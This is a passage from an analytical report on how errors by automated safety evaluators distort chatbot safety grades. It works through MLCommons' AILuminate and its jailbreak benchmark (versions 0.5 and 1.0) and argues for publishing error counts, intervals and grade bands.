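The false-safe rates need the same calculation with violating responses, plus a small-sample adjustment if there are few of them.

Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and the difference in 1 − a − b between the systems. The difference alone can miss unequal errors. In the hypothetical example with scores of 46% and 60%, 1 − a − b is 0.6 for both systems, so the difference is zero (own arithmetic). The difference was also inconclusive on Fiedler's engineering questions, where its interval included zero with Mistral Large as the judge. Yet that judge accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, and it gave Gemma a lead of 9.3 points when the true lead was 1.2.

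An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify pooling, as Fiedler also warns. If the real error rates are 3% and 6%, samples of 200 acceptable responses from each system would typically give an interval from −1.1 to 7.1 points, which includes zero despite the real difference. With 500 from each, the interval would typically run from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero (own arithmetic).

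A better standard is the largest gap between the evaluator's error rates on the two systems that would leave the grade unchanged. For the illustrative pair with true rates of 2%, that is about 2.5 points in either direction. If the evaluator's false-unsafe rate is 3% on both systems, 500 labels per system would give a margin of error of 2.1 points, just within that limit.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
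| Both intervals fit inside the tolerable gap | Pool the labels and use one pair of error rates |
| Either interval extends beyond it | Use separate rates, or re-rate the flagged responses from both systems |
| The comparison still can't separate the possible grades | Don't compare the systems |

Some comparisons can't pass this check with any realistic sample. The illustrative system with a true rate of 5% has a ratio of 1.57, so close to the border with Good that a gap of about 0.36 percentage points in the false-unsafe rate would change its grade. Ruling out a gap that large would take about 17,000 acceptable responses from each system, more than the whole test provides (own arithmetic).

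Separate error rates for each system can also be too imprecise to help. For the two systems with true violation rates of 2%, correcting each score with its own 500 acceptable and 100 violating labels gives 2% ± 2.4 percentage points for the tested system and 2% ± 1.6 points for the reference, which leaves the ratio between them almost entirely undetermined.

Re-rating works much better in this case. People would read about 1,500 flagged responses from the two systems together, and the ratio of confirmed violations would be about 1, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.20, all within Good. The remaining risk is that the evaluator misses far more of one system's violations than of the other's. It would have to miss more than half of the tested system's violations to lower that system's expected ratio to Very Good. In that case, reading 500 of the system's responses that were rated safe would turn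 up about six violations, instead of the one or none expected at a false-safe rate of 5% (own arithmetic).

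## What to publish with a grade, shown on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons hasn't published error rates for AILuminate's evaluator, but it has for the evaluator in a related benchmark that tests how well chatbots resist jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of that benchmark, a draft released in October 2025. MLCommons tested 39 anonymized text chatbots on 1,200 prompts from AILuminate's public demo set, then tested them again on versions of the same prompts altered by known attacks. One evaluator judged both sets of responses, with a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%.

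In this case, correcting a score with those two rates gives impossible results, even though the rates should be enough for the correction. A benchmark therefore has to publish more than the two rates.

MLCommons grades AILuminate with an ensemble, but its jailbreak benchmark uses a single language model that follows written instructions. MLCommons replaced the ensemble for the jailbreak benchmark because the ensemble was designed for mostly safe responses and some of its members couldn't process the longest prompts. Another passage calls the new evaluator an improved subset of the old one, so it may be a former member. Because the two benchmarks use different evaluators, the jailbreak evaluator's error rates can't be used to correct AILuminate's scores. The limit of about 8% on the false-unsafe rate, which came from the jailbreak results, applies only to the jailbreak evaluator.

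### Which denominators the rates use

Goel and colleagues don't define their two error rates, which could be shares of the responses that are actually safe or unsafe, of the evaluator's safe or unsafe verdicts, or of all responses. Their results for five candidate evaluators show which definition they used, provided they tested all five on the same sample. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

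| Candidate | a | b | 1 − a − b | (1 − a) ÷ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 0.53 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.14 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 0.45 | 3.4 |

The rates cannot be shares of all responses. If they were, candidate 2's misses would mean that at least 84.8% of the sample was violating, and candidate 3's false alarms would mean that at least 75.9% was not, which adds up to more than 100%.

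The rates must be shares of each true class, because they can't be shares of verdicts either. If they were, violations would make up 70.3% of candidate 1's unsafe verdicts and 17.1% of its safe ones, so between 17.1% and 70.3% of the whole sample would be violating. The same reasoning for candidate 2 gives a range from 84.8% to 98.7%, and no sample fits both ranges (own arithmetic).

Goel and colleagues chose candidate 1 for its balance of the two errors, with priority on a low false-safe rate. It also has the highest value of 1 − a − b, which makes it the best candidate for measuring how much a score changes under attack. Candidate 4 would distort grades less, because grades depend on a ratio and candidate 4 raises far fewer false alarms for each violation it catches.

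### Scores that are too low to be possible

If the evaluator wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses from every system, even a chatbot that never broke the policy would score about 29.7%. But the 39 systems averaged only 20.1% before the attacks. Three of them earned Very Good, which requires a score of 7.7% or less.

Chance can't explain scores that low. The sampling margin on 1,200 prompts is about 2.6 percentage points at a score of 29.7%. Goel and colleagues don't report a margin for the estimated false-unsafe rate, but it would be about 9 points even if the validation sample had only 100 acceptable responses (own arithmetic).

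The published rate must therefore be too high for the unattacked responses. The likely reason is that Goel and colleagues applied all of the attack techniques to their validation set of 921 items, and a response to a disguised request is much harder to judge than a plain refusal of a direct one.

The attacks aren't the whole explanation, though. No system was graded better than Good under attack, and only one of the three Very Good systems fell as far as Fair. The other two must have been graded Good, so they scored below 23.1% under attack (own arithmetic). The evaluator's false-unsafe rate on those two systems must also have been below 29.7%.

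This problem does not arise at baseline in the benchmark's smaller test of systems that take images as well as text. Goel and colleagues measured the test's evaluator on unattacked prompts and found a false-safe rate of 5.5% and a false-unsafe rate of 9.0%. Before the attacks, an average of 16.75% of the five systems' responses were rated violating, which is above the false-unsafe rate. Nobody has published the evaluator's error rates on attacked prompts, so the 42% score under attack cannot be corrected in the same way.

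### How much safety fell under attack

The benchmark's headline measure is the resilience gap, which is the safe rate before the attacks minus the safe rate under attack. For text systems, the safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Goel and colleagues print the fall as "19.81%", but MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* makes clear that the figure is in percentage points. The fall was about 25% of the original safe rate (own arithmetic).

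A difference between two runs has one advantage over a single score. If both error rates stay the same, the false-unsafe rate b cancels:

measured change = (1 − a − b) × true change

The true fall can't be the roughly 37 points obtained by dividing the measured fall of 19.81 points by 1 − a − b, which is 0.53. The same error rates would correct the average violating rate before the attacks to (20.1 − 29.7) ÷ 0.532, or −18%. A violating rate can't be negative, and this one accounts for about half of the 37 points.

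If the published rates are instead right on average for the attacked responses, the true violating rate under attack is about 19%. On that assumption, the next table keeps the false-safe rate at 17.1% and varies only the false-unsafe rate before the attacks (own arithmetic).

| False-unsafe rate before attacks | True violating rate before attacks | True fall in the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29.7% | −18% (impossible) | 37 points |
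| 20% | 0.2% | 19 points |
| 10% | 14% | 5 points |
| 5% | 19% | none |

The measured fall of 20 points could reflect a true fall of almost the same size, or the attacks could have made the evaluator less accurate without making the chatbots less safe. The second explanation is unlikely, because plenty of other research has found that jailbreaks work. But these results can't rule it out, because MLCommons didn't publish the evaluator's error rates on unattacked responses.

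The rates will probably change, because attacked systems often answer in unusual formats, which are harder for both evaluators and people to judge. Evaluator accuracy also varied with the attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

The change in the evaluator's error rates under attack also affects the grades. MLCommons grades attacked systems with the same boundaries as unattacked ones, based on a reference that scored about 15.4% without attacks. The tested system's score therefore includes the errors the evaluator makes on attacked responses, while the reference's score includes those it makes on ordinary responses. With the published error rates, a chatbot that never broke the policy under attack would have an expected score of 29.7%, or 1.9 times the reference, and be graded Fair. It could break the policy in up to 31% of responses before its grade fell to Poor (own arithmetic).

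Goel and colleagues say the grading function compensates for evaluator noise. That may be partly true of the grades before the attacks, but it does little to justify the grades under attack.

### Version 1.0

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, with lower evaluator error rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported that version's results in October. The systems, prompts, attacks and evaluator all changed, so differences between the two versions' results don't show whether chatbots became safer.

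| | Version 0.5 (text) | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 39 | 8 |
| Original prompts | 1,200 | 264 |
| Validation sample | 921 items | 859 responses |
| False-safe rate | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| False-unsafe rate | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Measured violating rate before attacks | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Measured violating rate under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Fall in the safe rate | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |

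This time the paper gives the denominator for each error rate. The evaluator passed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of nonviolating ones. Maple and colleagues say both rates are worse than their target and that readers shouldn't treat the measured percentages as precise.

The results are again lower than the published false-unsafe rate of 37.9% would allow, this time by a wider margin. Under attack, the evaluator marked an average of 22.7% of responses unsafe in the hazard category with the highest average, and 35.7% for the most effective type of attack. Before the attacks, the average for violent crimes was 1.56%, which is three unsafe verdicts in 192 responses. Even if all three were false alarms, the evaluator's false-unsafe rate on those responses was probably below 5% (own arithmetic).

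The validation sample consisted of attacked responses, so the difference between attacked and unattacked responses can't explain the scores under attack. Either the sample differs from the benchmark's attacked responses in some other way, or its labels are unreliable. The sample covered only 15 original prompts, 10 attacks and 12 systems, and it didn't include two attacks that MLCommons added later. Maple and colleagues found that the human labels seemed to depend more on which system wrote a response than on which person labelled it.

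Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final judgment, and one person labelled each of the remaining 819. The effect of a few labelling mistakes depends on the share of responses that were violating, which the paper doesn't report. If 80% were violating and the labels were wrong for 5% of each class, an evaluator whose false-unsafe rate was really 15% would appear to have a rate of about 27% (own arithmetic). Most of the extra false alarms would be real violations that the rater had marked as acceptable.

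Three of the eight systems had fewer unsafe verdicts under attack than before. If the attacks truly made the systems less safe, constant error rates can't explain that reversal, because they only multiply the true change by a positive number, which doesn't alter its direction. The systems may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, the evaluator may have misread the responses, or chance may have played a part. For a system with the average score before the attacks, the sampling margin on 264 prompts is about 3.8 points, ignoring any gain in precision from reusing the same prompts (own arithmetic). That is larger than the 3.3-point resilience gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

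Maple and colleagues rightly withhold each system's results by hazard category because they can't give an honest margin of error. The evaluator returns only a binary verdict, so they could calculate the sampling error but not the evaluator's error. Yet they publish overall grades and resilience gaps for each named system, which come from the same evaluator. An overall grade rests on more responses, but it has the same evaluator bias.

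### What results pages and checklists leave out

A buyer who looks up a chatbot's grade is unlikely to read a technical paper. MLCommons gives both error rates for version 0.5 in its answers to common questions and calls them "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". The text of the results page for that version has the grade boundaries for all 39 systems. On the benchmark's main page, MLCommons reports that none of the 39 did as well under attack as before. Neither includes the error rates or the warning, though these are the pages where a buyer would most need the warning.

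Buyers could instead rely on a review of the benchmark itself. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 ways of misleading their users. Of the 26 benchmarks scored, which did not include the jailbreak benchmark, AILuminate had the highest average, 74 out of 100, with 77 for correctness and 81 for consistency.

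BenchRisk awards points for precautions. Each possible failure has a severity and starts with a likelihood of 1, and each precaution reduces one or both by a fixed fraction. For example, letting developers run a benchmark without limit has a severity of 0.8. Restricting those runs cuts the likelihood by 70% and earns the benchmark 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points.

One of the 57 failures BenchRisk lists is an evaluator that performs poorly on all systems. A benchmark can earn points for addressing this failure if its developers improve the evaluator until they measure "adequate" performance. BenchRisk doesn't require them to publish the error rate or define what counts as adequate, and its maintainers accept developers' own statements without evidence. When five reviewers separately assessed one benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of 196 possible precautions. AILuminate's high score is decent evidence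 that its developers thought about many risks, but very little evidence of how often the evaluator is wrong. BenchRisk and AILuminate share at least one author, which McGregor and colleagues disclose.

The risk questionnaire in the AILuminate paper has the same weakness. It contradicts the main text on whether the false-unsafe rate is low or high, but both descriptions could be sincere if their writers had different standards for what counts as low.

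### What to publish

MLCommons has published more about the jailbreak evaluator than about AILuminate's, which is why readers can see the inconsistencies. The table lists what a benchmark should publish with its grades and why each item is needed for the jailbreak results.

| What to publish | What it would settle in the jailbreak results |
|---|---|
| Both error rates, with the four counts behind them | Which denominators version 0.5 used, and how precise the rates are in either version |
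| An interval for each rate, allowing for related prompts | Whether imprecise rates could explain part of the mismatch |
| The validation sample's systems, hazards and attacks, and how testers chose the responses | Why the rates don't fit the benchmark's own scores |
| The number of raters and their agreement | How much of the measured error comes from the labels |
| Separate rates for attacked and unattacked responses, and for each system if possible | How much of the fall in safety is real |
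| A band on each grade, covering evaluator and sampling error | Which grades the evidence supports |

The four counts matter most, because anyone can use them to calculate the rates, both shares of wrong verdicts and simple intervals. Publishing the counts wouldn't reveal the evaluator's model, its instructions or any test prompt, so it would barely help developers game the benchmark.

Confidence intervals would be too narrow if they ignored that many responses come from related prompts. If half of the 859 responses in the version 1.0 sample were acceptable, the margin of error for the false-unsafe rate would be about 4.6 points, assuming the responses were independent. But they came from only 15 original prompts. With an intraclass correlation of just 0.1 among responses to the same original prompt, the margin would nearly double, to about 9 points (own arithmetic).

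MLCommons (2026) recommends examining the evaluator separately for each family of attacks, because an average can hide consistent blind spots. The recommendation comes from a review of lessons from version 0.7, which developed the benchmark's methods and wasn't a full release. Maple and colleagues found one such blind spot and left that attack out of their results, but they still report only one pair of error rates for the rest.

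Goel and colleagues also suggest that testers reword or restyle responses to see whether the verdicts change, keep a rotating set of difficult cases for checking each release, and choose evaluators from different developers than the systems they judge. These steps would help find errors but wouldn't measure how common they are.

They also propose setting a precision target before collecting labels. Testers would choose ε, the largest acceptable error as a fraction of the estimated rate, and δ, the accepted chance of missing the target. For rates below a threshold, γ, an absolute error limit would apply instead. This is useful because low rates need many more labels to reach the same relative precision. If ε is 10% and δ is 5%, the usual formula requires about 900 acceptable responses to estimate a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%, and about 12,400 to estimate a rate of 3% (own arithmetic). Goel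 and colleagues cite a sequential method that stops once it meets the target and often needs about one-eighth as many labels.

Benchmark developers who can't measure error rates separately for every system can at least compare their published false-unsafe rate with the benchmark's lowest scores, which takes a few minutes and no new labels. If the scores are clearly lower than the rate, the developers should explain the mismatch before using the rate to correct or defend any grade.

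For a test as small as version 1.0, people could check every unsafe verdict. If MLCommons applied 11 attacks to each of the 264 prompts, the eight systems had about 4,600 flagged responses in total. Three raters spending two minutes each per response would need about 460 hours (own arithmetic). This would remove the false alarms from the results both with and without attacks. Raters should also read a sample of the responses judged safe, since attacks may change how many violations the evaluator misses.

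### When a band crosses a grade boundary

A band is useful only if the benchmark has a rule for bands that cover more than one grade. The benchmark could publish the measured grade and put the band in a note, but many buyers would read only the grade. It could instead publish the worst grade in the band, which protects buyers but marks a vendor down for the benchmark's own imprecision.

Publishing the range is fairer to both buyers and vendors. A buyer who requires Good can treat "Good or Fair" as not meeting the requirement, and a vendor isn't labelled Fair when the evidence isn't enough to distinguish Fair from Good.

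| Grades covered by the band | What to publish |
|---|---|
| One | That grade |
| Two neighbouring grades | Both, such as "Good or Fair", until re-rating narrows the band |
| Three or more | The measured scores and the band, without a grade |

The band should use the corrected ratio, because a narrow interval around a biased ratio could fall entirely within the wrong grade. For the illustrative system, the rule gives "Good or Fair" before people re-rate the flagged responses from both systems and "Fair" afterwards.

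Suppose a hypothetical system scores 35% under attack on version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, which is 2.3 times the reference score and earns a grade of Fair. Suppose also that the evaluator's false-unsafe rate is between 7.7% and 29.7% on the attacked responses and between 0% and 7.7% on the reference's unattacked ones, with a false-safe rate of 17.1% on both. The system's true violating rate is then between 10% and 36%, and the reference's is between 10% and 19%. The true ratio could be from about 0.5 to 3.5, which covers Good, Fair and Poor (own arithmetic). Under this rule, MLCommons would publish the 35% and the band but no grade.

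Attacked and unattacked responses can have different false-unsafe rates, so the two rates have to vary separately here. Applying one correction to both scores would make the band much narrower than the evidence supports. Measuring the evaluator separately on each kind of response would justify a narrower band.

The benchmark should fix its rule before anyone sees the results. Some of Maple's co-authors work at companies that build chatbots. One works at Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight systems tested. With a rule set in advance, nobody has to decide case by case whether a borderline system gets the better grade.
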